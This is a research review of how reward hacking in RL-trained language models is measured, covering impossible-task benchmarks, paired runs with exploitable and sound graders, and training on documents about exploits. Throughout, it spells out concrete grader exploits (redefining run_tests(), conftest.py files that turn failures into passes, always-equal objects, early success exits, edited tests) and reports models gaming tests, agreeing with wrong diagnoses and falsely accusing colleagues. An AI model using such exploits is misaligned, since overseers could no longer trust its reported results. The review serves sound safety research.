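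At the end of training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest recognition score, 0.82, but exploited in 48% of attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B scored 0.78 and exploited in 65%. Llama's safety training may have kept it from using exploits it understood, as Beigi and colleagues suggest. But the smaller Llama model might also have been worse at producing exploits, since inventing one in the middle of a task is harder than explaining one on the page. In another experiment, they switched a single 14-billion-parameter checkpoint to training on a correct reward. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps while its recognition score stayed near 0.73, so a loss of understanding can't explain the fall.

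### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

Impossible tasks can test whether a checkpoint strong enough to solve ordinary tasks honestly will exploit the grader when it has no honest way to pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. It uses 103 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, a duplicate test expects a different answer from the original, so no ordinary function can pass both. The prompt tells the model to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore counts as an exploit, without a judge having to interpret the model's behavior.

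In the duration task, this would mean adding a test that expects "1h30m" to give 95 minutes. A checkpoint that converts durations perfectly would then get a failing test, as a weak checkpoint does.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. To pass, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls to return different outputs for the same input.

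Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used the benchmark to compare a model before and after RL. They trained GPT-OSS 20B on exploitable coding tasks, and its exploit rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on the SWE-bench version and on a set of single-turn tasks with openly flawed scoring rules, so how much the two checkpoints appear to differ depends on the benchmark. The impossible LiveCodeBench tasks can't be solved honestly, so better honest work can't explain the increase there. Greater skill at exploiting could, and a told rate from before the RL would help to rule that out.

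Impossible tasks have several other limits:

- **They still require ability.** A model that tries to cheat and fails scores the same as one that refuses. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because on harder ones they needed longer to understand the code.
- **The wording of the prompt can swamp other differences.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. The weights were the same, so the 92% is a lower bound on what GPT-5 could do and the 1% is evidence about what it would do under that prompt.
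- **The surroundings matter.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- **A pass need not be deliberate.** A model may trust a test over the written description, as a programmer might if the description looked out of date. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and the researchers could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.
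- **Some tasks may not be impossible.** For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the original fix and an empty one against the altered tests. They removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones because one of these passed. They had no standard solutions for a similar check on LiveCodeBench.

Impossible tasks also can't show how often a model exploits when honest work would have succeeded. Measuring that requires tasks that have honest solutions but are easy to cheat on, like those in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). Because a model can pass such tasks either honestly or by cheating, Gabor and colleagues looked for exploits with hidden tests, a judging model and a check for edited test files. The judging model worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Using both kinds of task shows whether a checkpoint that rarely exploits on solvable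 problems still rarely does so when it can't succeed honestly.

### Exploits without exploit training

Models sometimes behave like exploiters in an environment they were never trained in. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small grid games for testing RL agents, into text. Several of the games have two scores. The observed reward is the flawed score that the agent would receive in training, and the hidden reward reflects what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the available moves but doesn't explain the goal or the rewards.

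Çağatan and Zhao ran four models through 100 episodes of each game. In Tomato Watering, an agent can interfere with its own observations so that every plant looks watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 28.09 and a hidden reward of 13.39. The researchers conclude that exploitation emerges without task-specific training. But the models had already been trained with RL, since their developers typically use it for code and mathematics.

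A gap between the two scores doesn't show that a model found an exploit and chose to use it. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the lack of supervision would take the shortcut only when the supervisor was gone, so the models more likely didn't know about the penalty. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini appeared to exploit the reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile to collect points instead of completing laps, but its observed reward was only 9.43. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned 24.07.

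Good scores can also be accidental. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

To check whether the models had merely misunderstood the task, the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, just over halfway to the 48.42 that the Thinking model reached without being told. Not knowing the goal therefore explains much, but not all, of the original failure.

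They then trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on some of the games using GRPO. Before RL, all four scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward. After RL, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models had observed rewards of about 22 in Boat Race and hidden rewards near zero. Longer histories, finer-grained credit for individual moves and prompts that encouraged exploration did not prevent this kind of failure in the games where the researchers tried them. The models never happened to complete a lap in Boat Race, so GRPO could not reinforce that behavior.

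Çağatan and Zhao find no gap before RL and take this as confirmation that RL produced it. RL did produce the behaviour, but a model that can barely play the game has little chance to exploit it. The low starting scores therefore don't show whether RL created the willingness to exploit or supplied only the skill.

### Prompts, matched tasks and numbers of attempts

**Prompt format.** A base model continues text and may not recognise the markers that separate turns in a chat. Çağatan and Zhao trained only instruction-tuned models because small pretrained ones often produced invalid moves. To include a base model, researchers can present the task to every checkpoint as a partly finished work log. The log would include a few examples of opening and editing files on unrelated problems, but no example of an exploit.

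A control task can show whether the format works. In the duration task, researchers could ask each checkpoint to correct a spelling mistake in a comment in the test file, which takes the same skills as changing an expected answer. If the base model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the RL checkpoint in 95%, their exploit rates are not yet comparable. Højmark and colleagues also checked capabilities when they compared checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. An exploit rate that differs more between two reasonable formats than between the checkpoints is another warning sign.

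Researchers can first run every task with a sound grader and record how often each checkpoint solves it honestly. They can then compare exploit rates only on tasks that the checkpoints solve about equally often, such as those that each checkpoint solves in fewer than 10% of attempts. If the difference in exploit rates disappears, unequal honest ability probably caused it.

Matching can fail if it relies on too few attempts. A checkpoint that solves a task 30% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 24% of the time, making the task look impossible for it. New attempts on the chosen tasks reveal the mistake, because the checkpoints' honest solve rates no longer match. Matched tasks may also be unusual, since few problems are equally hard for a weak checkpoint and a strong one.

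Where matching isn't practical, it still helps to publish both the exploit rate and the honest solve rate. In EleutherAI's model card, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on documents about exploits used an exploit in 2.1% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original, while its honest solve rate fell from 15.3% to 7.9%. More failures gave it more opportunities to exploit, but not enough to explain the rise, because the exploit rate among attempts without an honest solution also rose, from about 1.1% to 2.3%.

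With one attempt per task, a 1% exploit rate could mean that the model exploits every task occasionally or a few tasks every time. Repeated attempts distinguish the two, and EleutherAI used 16 per problem. If the model exploits a task in 0.9% of attempts, 16 attempts have only a 13% chance of including an exploit, so finding none is weak evidence that the model can't exploit that task. Even after 300 independent attempts with no exploits, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. For rarer exploits, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes how to estimate the rate from samples steered towards the exploit.

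Sixteen attempts at one task are less informative than single attempts at 16 tasks, because the one task's quirks affect all 16 attempts. Researchers should therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. If the exploit rate changes sharply when they drop one or two tasks, they need more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones.

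## Repeating one RL run with an exploitable and a sound grader

Impossible tasks and prompts that ask for exploits show what a checkpoint can and will do, but not why it learned to do it. To test whether a particular flaw in a grader caused the behavior, researchers can train the same starting checkpoint twice, once with the flaw and once without it. Both runs use the same tasks, prompts, tools, number of steps and random seeds. In the duration task, the only difference would be whether the grader restores the original test file.

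### What the two runs separate

After training, researchers test the starting checkpoint and the final checkpoint from each run. All three face the same test environment with the flaw present, so that each has the same chance to exploit it. Suppose the exploit rate is 2% at the start, 5% after the run with the sound grader and 40% after the run with the exploitable one (these figures are invented). Then:

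effect of RL itself = 5% − 2% = 3 points

effect of rewarding exploits = 40% − 5% = 35 points

The 3 points could come from practice at handling files, or from a stronger habit of getting tests to pass. A team that had only the exploitable run would see a 38-point rise and might attribute all of it to the grader's flaw. RL itself accounts for 8% of the rise when measured in percentage points but 27% when measured in log-odds, because a change from 2% to 5% more than doubles the odds.

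The 35-point gap between the runs arises both because the exploitable grader rewards exploits and because the sound grader penalizes them. For example, suppose that in a GRPO group of eight attempts, two pass honestly, one edits the test file and five fail. The exploitable grader gives the attempt that edits the test file an advantage of +1.29. The sound grader gives it −0.58, because it counts as a failure in a group with two successes. The exploitable grader also lowers the advantage of each honest success from +1.73 to +1.29, so training reinforces honest solutions less.

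That loss of honest skill can be large. Wu and Tang's Phi model solved only 1.2% of held-out problems after training with access to the test function, compared with 15.2% without that access. Their Llama model solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8%. Part of a gap in exploit rates between the two runs can therefore reflect lost ability, so it helps to also test both final checkpoints on impossible tasks.

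Subtracting one run's results from the other's also removes the effect of whatever both graders reward. If both runs strengthen a score drive equally, the gap between them won't show it. The drive might still appear as a higher exploit rate when the model is tested with a flawed grader after the sound run than before it. A large gap doesn't establish a score drive either, since rewarding exploits could instead strengthen a collection of exploit patterns.

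Even carefully matched runs differ in some ways. The same seed can give both runs the same order of problems, but the models start to diverge at the first update where their scores differ, and they produce different attempts from then on. This divergence is part of the effect that researchers want to measure. The amount of learning can differ too. The model learns nothing from groups with identical scores, and a sound grader produces many of these on hard problems, so two runs of 200 steps may contain very different numbers of useful updates. The share of groups with mixed scores in each run is worth reporting.

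### Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Steering RL Training*. They used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with its written reasoning switched off. The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The researchers removed training problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, which left 992 for training, and used another 113 for testing. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems and 12% of the test problems.

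In the exploitable environment, each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines its own run_tests(), it replaces the real one, and the answer passes even if the new function does nothing. The prompt doesn't mention that this is possible. The researchers consider this flaw a realistic mistake because a developer could easily load the tests before running the model's code.

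Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, or 51,200 attempts. Each condition had three runs with different seeds. An attempt counted as an exploit only if the code passed the model's own tests and failed the real ones.

| Share of test attempts | Starting model | Trained without the loophole | Trained with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | about 0% | about 0% | about 79% |
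| Correct solutions that also replace the tests | under 0.1% | not stated | about 14% |

A definition based on acts would therefore put the final rate at about 93%. Every run with the loophole learned to exploit it, after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The test prompts used other names for the function, such as verify_answer, so the model had learned more than to write one fixed name. By the arithmetic above, RL itself contributed almost nothing and the exploitable environment contributed about 79 points.

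Besides the flaw, the two environments differ in their prompts. Only the exploitable run's prompts include a sentence mentioning an evaluation function, so the model in the sound run never practised on prompts that name one. That sentence alone has little effect on the starting model, which replaced or tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of attempts, but it could matter more during training. A cleaner control would keep the sentence in both runs and have the sound grader call the real tests under a private name.

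#### Was the model confused?

A model might write run_tests() because it interprets the prompt as a request to demonstrate its code. Some of Qwen's functions fit this explanation, such as those that print results without checking them. Others returned immediately or contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's own faulty solution.

The starting rate of 0.09% shows that the prompt alone rarely produces the behaviour. The researchers argue that it also rules out confusion as the explanation, but GRPO reinforces an accidental exploit just as strongly as a deliberate one, so the low starting rate doesn't show that the model understood what it was doing later.

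Two variations of the prompt test more directly whether the model exploits the grader because it is confused about the function's purpose. One explains that run_tests() checks the cases with assertions and raises an error if any case fails. The model still learned to exploit the grader, but at a rate of only about 21%. The other states that writing the function will overwrite the one used for evaluation, and the model's exploit rate was higher than with the first variation. The model can therefore learn the exploit without this confusion, though confusion may explain part of the original 79%. The warning in the second variation also reveals the exploit, and the model could read it as permission. The researchers ran each variation only once, so some of the difference between 79% and 21% could be chance.

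#### Removing exploits from the updates

One of the interventions in *Steering RL Training* helps to separate the effect of rewarding exploits from the effect of the low score that a sound grader would give them. The researchers identified exploits with perfect accuracy and dropped them before updating the model, so exploits earned no reward but didn't count as failures either. The exploit rate still gradually rose to 0.9%.

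In a follow-up paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, the same researchers (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the procedure with ten seeds and twice as many steps. Exploitation went much further this time, taking over in four of the ten runs. The filter removed only attempts that failed the real tests, so correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in, earned full reward and made replacing the tests more common.

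This result weakens the case that successful exploits cause the whole effect. Training can also spread an exploit by rewarding honest solutions that happen to include it. This could happen even with a sound grader if the prompts named the evaluation function, because a correct solution with a useless extra function would still pass. The original runs with a sound grader could not test this because their prompts didn't name the function.

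#### Variation across seeds and problems

In the follow-up, all ten runs with the loophole learned to exploit it on the standard problems. On an easier set, where the starting model solved 49% of problems, only six of ten did, and exploitation began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the other four were probably not just slow to find the loophole. The effect of a grader flaw therefore depends on the training problems, as GRPO's arithmetic predicts.

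The easy runs also show why three seeds may be too few. If each run has a 60% chance of learning the exploit, all three runs will learn it 22% of the time and none will 6% of the time, so two teams repeating the same experiment could reach opposite conclusions about whether the flaw matters. Even if all three runs with the exploitable grader learn the exploit and none with the sound grader do, the evidence is only moderate. If the grader made no difference and three of the six runs learned the exploit, those three would all be runs with the exploitable grader one time in 20. With ten runs per grader and ten of the 20 learning the exploit, the chance that all ten used the exploitable grader is about one in 185,000.

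Testing each final checkpoint on more problems doesn't help with this, because it only measures the same few runs more precisely. An average over runs can also mislead. Most of the earlier study's runs with interventions either stopped exploiting completely or reached rates of 40% to 60%, so researchers should report each run's result alongside the average.

### Changing only a reward weight

Wong and colleagues also built an environment in which the two runs use identical prompts. The model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. Other models extract the factual claims and check them against the person's Wikipedia article. The main parts of the reward are:

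- correctness, the share of claims that the article supports
- detail, the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1
- quality, a judging model's score between 0 and 1

In the control runs, all three criteria have equal weight. In the exploitable runs, detail counts double, so the model can raise its score by padding the biography with invented details.

If a biography makes five claims and two are true, adding a false claim lowers correctness from 2/5 to 2/6, a loss of 1/15, and raises detail by 1/15. Ignoring quality, the model gains nothing when the two are weighted equally and gains 1/15 when detail has double weight. The change in the grader is small, but the results over 200 steps and ten seeds were very different.

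| Average score | Before training | Equal weights | Detail counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |

Comparing correctness before and after training in the exploitable runs alone can greatly understate the effect of the changed weight. Correctness fell by 0.12 in those runs but rose by 0.26 in the control runs, so the changed weight lowered correctness by 0.38 relative to the control runs, about three times the drop within the exploitable runs.

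The control grader is less exploitable, but it isn't fully sound. If only one of an answer's five claims is true, adding a false one lowers the correctness score by 1/30 but raises the detail score by 1/15, so the total rises even with equal weights. The starting model's answers were roughly like this. The gap between the two runs may therefore be smaller than it would be with a control grader that never rewarded invented claims.

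In the researchers' third environment, the starting model already exploits the grader. Patients ask medical questions and suggest a diagnosis, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earns the model half as much reward as a correct answer. The best interventions reduced the rate of such agreement by 22 to 23 points, to the level of the runs without the loophole. The loophole had therefore added about that much to a rate that was already above zero. The prompts also differ in this comparison, because the runs without the loophole leave out the patient's suggestion.

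### Character-trained models after two kinds of coding RL

Khursheed and colleagues trained models to follow a written set of rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation, and then compared coding RL with and without deliberate loopholes. They started from GPT-OSS 20B and taught the rules with synthetic documents, SFT and RL. One version, "assigned rules", learned that the rules apply because they are in its constitution. In the "value-grounded" version, most of the rules follow from a commitment to American interests.

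The researchers then trained each version with two kinds of RL, for 50 steps each. Ordinary coding RL used bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith, and the grader restored the tests and their configuration before scoring. Exploit-rewarding RL used a mix of deliberately exploitable coding environments. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, the assigned-rules model exploited the grader in 0.5% of attempts after ordinary RL and 52% after exploit-rewarding RL. The value-grounded model's rates were 6.4% and 13%.

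The table applies the same arithmetic to these rates and to the models' rates of lying on a benchmark called MASK.

| Measure and model | Before | After ordinary RL | After exploit-rewarding RL | Change under ordinary RL | Gap between the two kinds of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits, assigned rules | 0.5% | 0.5% | 52% | none | +51.5 points |
| Exploits, value-grounded | below 6.4% | 6.4% | 13% | a rise | +6.6 points |
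| Lying, assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% | +6.6 points | +4.2 points |
| Lying, value-grounded | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% | +4.5 points | −2.7 points |

Lying rose in both models after exploit-rewarding RL, but it also rose after ordinary RL, and the value-grounded model's increase was larger after ordinary RL. Without the ordinary run, a researcher might conclude that learning to exploit had made the models less honest.

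Ordinary RL, with protected tests, raised or lowered exploitation depending on the benchmark. On Impossible-SWEbench, it lowered both models' exploit rates below their starting levels. On School of Reward Hacks, a set of short tasks whose prompts include a flawed scoring rule, it raised the assigned-rules model's rate from 23% to 30%. A growing score drive could explain this rise, but the result comes from a single run and has other possible explanations.

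#### Different tasks as well as different graders

The two kinds of RL used different tasks, so the gaps in the table don't isolate the effect of the grader. Ordinary RL consisted only of fixing bugs in existing software. The exploitable mixture also included synthetic programming tasks, competition problems with visible tests, and tasks that asked the model to rebuild part of a software library while the original was still installed.

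This difference could affect both benchmarks. Impossible-LiveCodeBench consists of competition problems, which appear in the exploitable mixture but not in the ordinary run. Impossible-SWEbench resembles the bug-fixing tasks in the ordinary run, so exploitation may have fallen there because the model practised similar tasks with protected tests. The same RL on competition problems might not have lowered the rate.

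Khursheed and colleagues used the ordinary run to check whether their RL method causes exploitation even without deliberate loopholes. The run suits that purpose, and the assigned-rules result on Impossible-LiveCodeBench is reassuring. Measuring the grader's effect would require a sound version of each exploitable task. The researchers could create these versions by restoring edited tests, scoring competition problems on hidden cases and uninstalling the library that the model is supposed to rebuild.

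Another weakness is the small number of runs. The value-grounded and assigned-rules models each had one ordinary run. The value-grounded model had three exploit-rewarding runs, and the assigned-rules model had two after the researchers excluded one in which the model had mostly stopped producing reasoning. Unmodified GPT-OSS 20B had no ordinary run, so its rise from 3% to 38% can't be divided in the same way.

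After exploit-rewarding RL, the two character-trained models differed by 39 points on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, but the researchers found that repeated runs of the same model differed at least as much. If runs can vary that much, the value-grounded model's 6.6-point gap could easily be chance. The assigned-rules model's 51.5-point gap is more convincing, although its size is uncertain.

### How a paired comparison can mislead

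A grader that researchers believe is sound may have flaws they haven't found. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes models that copied reference solutions left in build folders, package archives and caches. In one early run, models copied solutions in 12.33% of all attempts at a set of coding tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned reward. So at most 29% of attempts earned reward, and at most 16.5% earned it without copying.

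Suppose a leak like this raised the sound run's final exploit rate in the invented example from 5% to 15%. The estimated effect of rewarding exploits would fall from 35 points to 25, and the apparent effect of RL itself would rise from 3 points to 13. Researchers can reduce this risk by searching for exploits before training and reading a sample of the sound run's rewarded attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) searched its coding environments in this way and found many exploits that hadn't been seen during training and that the existing clean-up had missed.

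Prompts can make exploitation look easier to learn than it normally is. Besides the run_tests() loophole, *Steering RL Training* tested two others in which the prompt contains the evaluation function and tells the model to include it in the answer. Even the starting model and the model trained without a loophole changed or weakened that function in some attempts, and the researchers could not always tell deliberate tampering from careless copying. They chose run_tests() as their main loophole partly because the starting model rarely exploited it.

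A planted loophole may also be easier to find than a natural one. Qwen's starting rate of 0.09% meant about one exploit or attempted exploit every four steps, so GRPO soon had something to reinforce. If the exploit had appeared only once in a million attempts, a run of 51,200 attempts would have had about a 5% chance of producing it. Finding no gap between the two graders in such a run would be weak evidence about what would happen in a longer one. Developers' training may also contain only a few flawed tasks, whereas every task was exploitable in Khursheed and colleagues' RL that rewarded exploits.

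A grader's natural flaws can still produce a clear effect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with a weaker judging model, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The judges credit answers for meeting the criteria in a rubric. With the weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The starting figures are high because the judge already made mistakes, so the rise is better evidence than the figures themselves that training exploited those mistakes. One measure of performance peaked at 0.293 at step 200 with the weaker judge. With the stronger judge, it reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

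That study also found the same pattern with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which makes it less likely that only small models behave this way. The Qwen results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model that solved few of its problems. A stronger model would need the run_tests() loophole less, but it might discover exploits that Qwen would never produce. Because Qwen wrote no reasoning, there is no record of whether it ever considered its grader.

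The result can also depend on the starting checkpoint. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), exploitation stayed near zero throughout RL when the researchers had removed examples of it from the earlier SFT data, although the model did exploit in another run with identical RL. A paired comparison therefore measures a grader's effect on one checkpoint, and another checkpoint may respond differently to the same flaw.

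## Varying what the model knows about exploits before RL

Checkpoints may respond differently to the same flaw because they differ in what they know about exploits when RL begins. To test this, researchers add that knowledge before RL, or put it in the prompt during RL, and compare the run with one that lacks it.

Knowing about exploits could lead a model to exploit graders before any exploit has earned reward, in which case the training text would itself be a cause. Or this knowledge could change little until the model trains with an exploitable grader, and then affect how soon and how completely the model turns to exploiting it.

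### A design with four runs

In the duration task, a model can pass without a working function by adding a file named conftest.py. Pytest, a common program for running Python tests, loads this file automatically, and code in the file can change a failed result to a pass. Researchers could train one copy of a checkpoint on documents that explain this, and another copy on an equal number about an unrelated subject. They would then start two RL runs from each copy, one with a grader that loads the file and one with a grader that deletes it before running the tests. The exploit rates below are invented.

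| Invented exploit rate after RL | Sound grader | Exploitable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated documents | 1% | 10% |
| Documents about the exploit | 3% | 60% |

The documents alone add 2 points, and the exploitable grader alone adds 9. The run with both ends at 60%, compared with the 12% expected if the two effects added up, so the documents mainly increased the effect of RL. The size of this interaction depends on the scale, since adding the two effects in log-odds predicts 25% rather than 12%.

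Researchers also need to measure exploitation rates during training, because final rates can hide an interaction. Both runs with the exploitable grader may end near 100% even if the documents made exploitation start much earlier.

The comparison copy is trained on unrelated documents because training on synthetic text can weaken a model. In an Anthropic study, Hu and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents about reward hacking wrote fewer correct Python functions and reached lower rewards in later RL. A comparison copy with no extra training would be better at honest work and so have less to gain from exploits.

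"Knowledge" means three things in these experiments. A model can know facts about an exploit, such as what conftest.py does, which it can use to carry it out. It can have trained on demonstrations, which are responses that use the exploit, and these make that particular action more likely. Or it can have learned that models like itself exploit their graders, without learning how, which gives it a character to imitate.

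### Documents about models that exploit their graders

The January 2025 study by Hu and colleagues varied the last of these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In the "pro-reward-hacking" collection, Claude tries to maximise its reward and always reward hacks when it can. In the "anti-reward-hacking" collection, Claude follows the user's intent and never reward hacks. Neither collection demonstrates an exploit. The researchers took pretrained models of several sizes, including a base version of Claude Haiku, and trained them further on one collection or the other.

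They then gave the models tasks such as writing a persuasive phone review from a specification, where exaggerating the phone's features counted as an exploit. Another model judged the responses and checked the written reasoning for talk of maximising reward.

| Model and measure | Before the documents | After anti-reward-hacking documents | After pro-reward-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL model, exploits | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
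| Haiku, exploits | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| XL model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Documents alone can therefore raise or lower the exploit rate, although not in every model. The pro-reward-hacking documents did not raise it in the L model, and the anti-reward-hacking documents did not lower it in the S model, which gave irrelevant answers 10% to 15% of the time.

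Many of the judging criteria were vague. One asked whether the response used "overly complex or pretentious language", which an honest response might also contain. To test a clearer and more serious exploit, the researchers showed the models flawed code for grading Python problems and counted attempts to overwrite the test function. They ran this test after a short RL stage that rewarded only the format of answers. Haiku tried the exploit most often after the pro-reward-hacking documents, but still in only 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without documents and 0.01% after the anti-reward-hacking documents. Only the model given the pro-reward-hacking documents succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

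The change was visible at the first checkpoint of document training, after 16 steps (about 15 million tokens), and most of it had happened by step 64 (about 59 million tokens). That is less than half of one pass through the pro-reward-hacking collection, which contained 149.9 million tokens. The anti-reward-hacking collection contained only 92.3 million, but the early timing suggests that the difference in size explains little of the difference in behaviour.

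Later training removed most of the effect. Test overwriting fell back to about zero after either ordinary SFT or RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. On the other tasks, models trained on the pro-reward-hacking documents still exploited slightly more often, but some of these differences could be due to chance. The lower exploit rates from the anti-reward-hacking documents persisted after RL but not after SFT. Developers normally use both kinds of training in sequence, which would probably have left even less of the effect.

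A small final experiment came closest to the four-run design. After SFT, all the models rarely reasoned about reward. The researchers then ran RL with a grader that accepted both intended solutions and exploits. Exploitation rose in every model, but those trained on the pro-reward-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. SFT had hidden an effect of the documents that RL could bring back. The experiment had no matching run with a grader that rejected exploits, so RL might have brought the effect back even without rewarding them.

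The documents also changed more than the model's beliefs about itself. The pro-reward-hacking collection claims that Anthropic's RL environments are vulnerable and that reward hacking is the most efficient way to maximise reward. A model with a score drive could act on those claims whatever it believed about Claude. The researchers found the S model recalling facts from the documents instead of reasoning about the request, so more reasoning about reward doesn't prove that a model has such a drive.

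*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the effect of including stories about AI behaviour earlier in training. When documents showing misaligned AIs made up about 1% of pretraining and mid-training text, the rate of misaligned answers to one set of questions rose from 45% to 51%. Documents showing well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%. The result makes it more plausible that a model adopts the habits of AIs described in its training text, although the questions did not test whether models exploit graders.

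### Documents and prompts that explain exploits

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave Anthropic's models facts about particular exploits and then trained them on coding tasks where those exploits worked. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe three exploits in that study:

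- ending the program with a success code before any test runs
- returning an object that counts as equal to every expected answer
- adding a conftest.py file that reports failed tests as passed

Some models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents and others from the prompt. Golechha and colleagues report that the models learned to exploit the grader and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. This spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour is called emergent misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, list sabotage and cooperation with malicious people among the results. They also write that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the exploits without documents or prompts. If so, a model in that setting almost had to know about the exploits before RL could reinforce them.

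#### The reproduction on Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, partly because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or RL environments. They used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS. Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints let them insert documents before post-training. The tasks were programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

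An attempt earned 1 point for putting its reasoning in the right format and 4 more if it also passed the tests, whether the model had solved the problem or exploited the grader. The RL algorithm was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Once every attempt in a group has the right format, the format point cancels out, and only passing affects which attempts the update reinforces.

In the document setting, each model trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents, then on 100,000 examples of ordinary instructions, then with RL. The RL prompts didn't mention the exploits. In the prompted setting, the model didn't train on the documents, but the prompt explained the exploits and told the model not to use them. A configuration mistake produced another useful setting, which combined the documents and the prompt.

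| Source of the facts | Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS, 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Learned to exploit in most runs | Learned to exploit in most runs |
| Documents only | Learned to exploit | Did not learn to exploit |
| Documents and prompt | Learned to exploit | Learned to exploit |

Before RL, the documents had taught the models about the exploits but rarely led to their use. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the three exploits in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On exploitable coding tasks with no description of the exploits, the document-trained models used them at a very low rate, and the original models never did.

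RL can reinforce an exploit that the model tries only very rarely, but in the document setting the researchers had to encourage exploration with larger groups of attempts and a looser limit on updates. GPT-OSS still didn't learn to exploit from the documents. OpenAI had already fully post-trained GPT-OSS, while the Olmo models received the documents before any post-training, so the failure could be due to OpenAI's earlier training, the timing of the documents, or the model family.

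Golechha and colleagues also found that models can learn to exploit from documents followed by RL, but they found much less consistent misalignment afterwards than MacDiarmid and colleagues did. The document-trained Olmo models had combined misalignment scores of 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs of the 7B model, and 6.3% and 5.7% in two runs of the 32B model. As a control, Golechha and colleagues repeated the RL with the exploits disabled. Judged by 95% confidence intervals, the 32B model's increase over this control was significant. The 7B model's increase was less clear because its control had also become somewhat more misaligned.

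Most of the increase came from one test, in which the model can falsely accuse a colleague for its own benefit. The two runs of the 7B model did so in 65% and 39% of cases, a large difference between repetitions of the same training. The combined scores look low partly because they are the sum of the four published test results divided by six. Two tests that the researchers dropped apparently still count as zeros. Averaging only the four gives 19% for the first 7B run instead of 12.8%.

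The studies disagree on two other points. Golechha and colleagues found that training on documents alone, before any RL, raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, while MacDiarmid and colleagues reported no such rise. Golechha and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompting, which tells the model during RL that exploiting the grader is acceptable so that it won't associate the behaviour with being bad. The evaluations differed because the reproduction used a stricter judge that no longer counted confused or garbled answers as misaligned.

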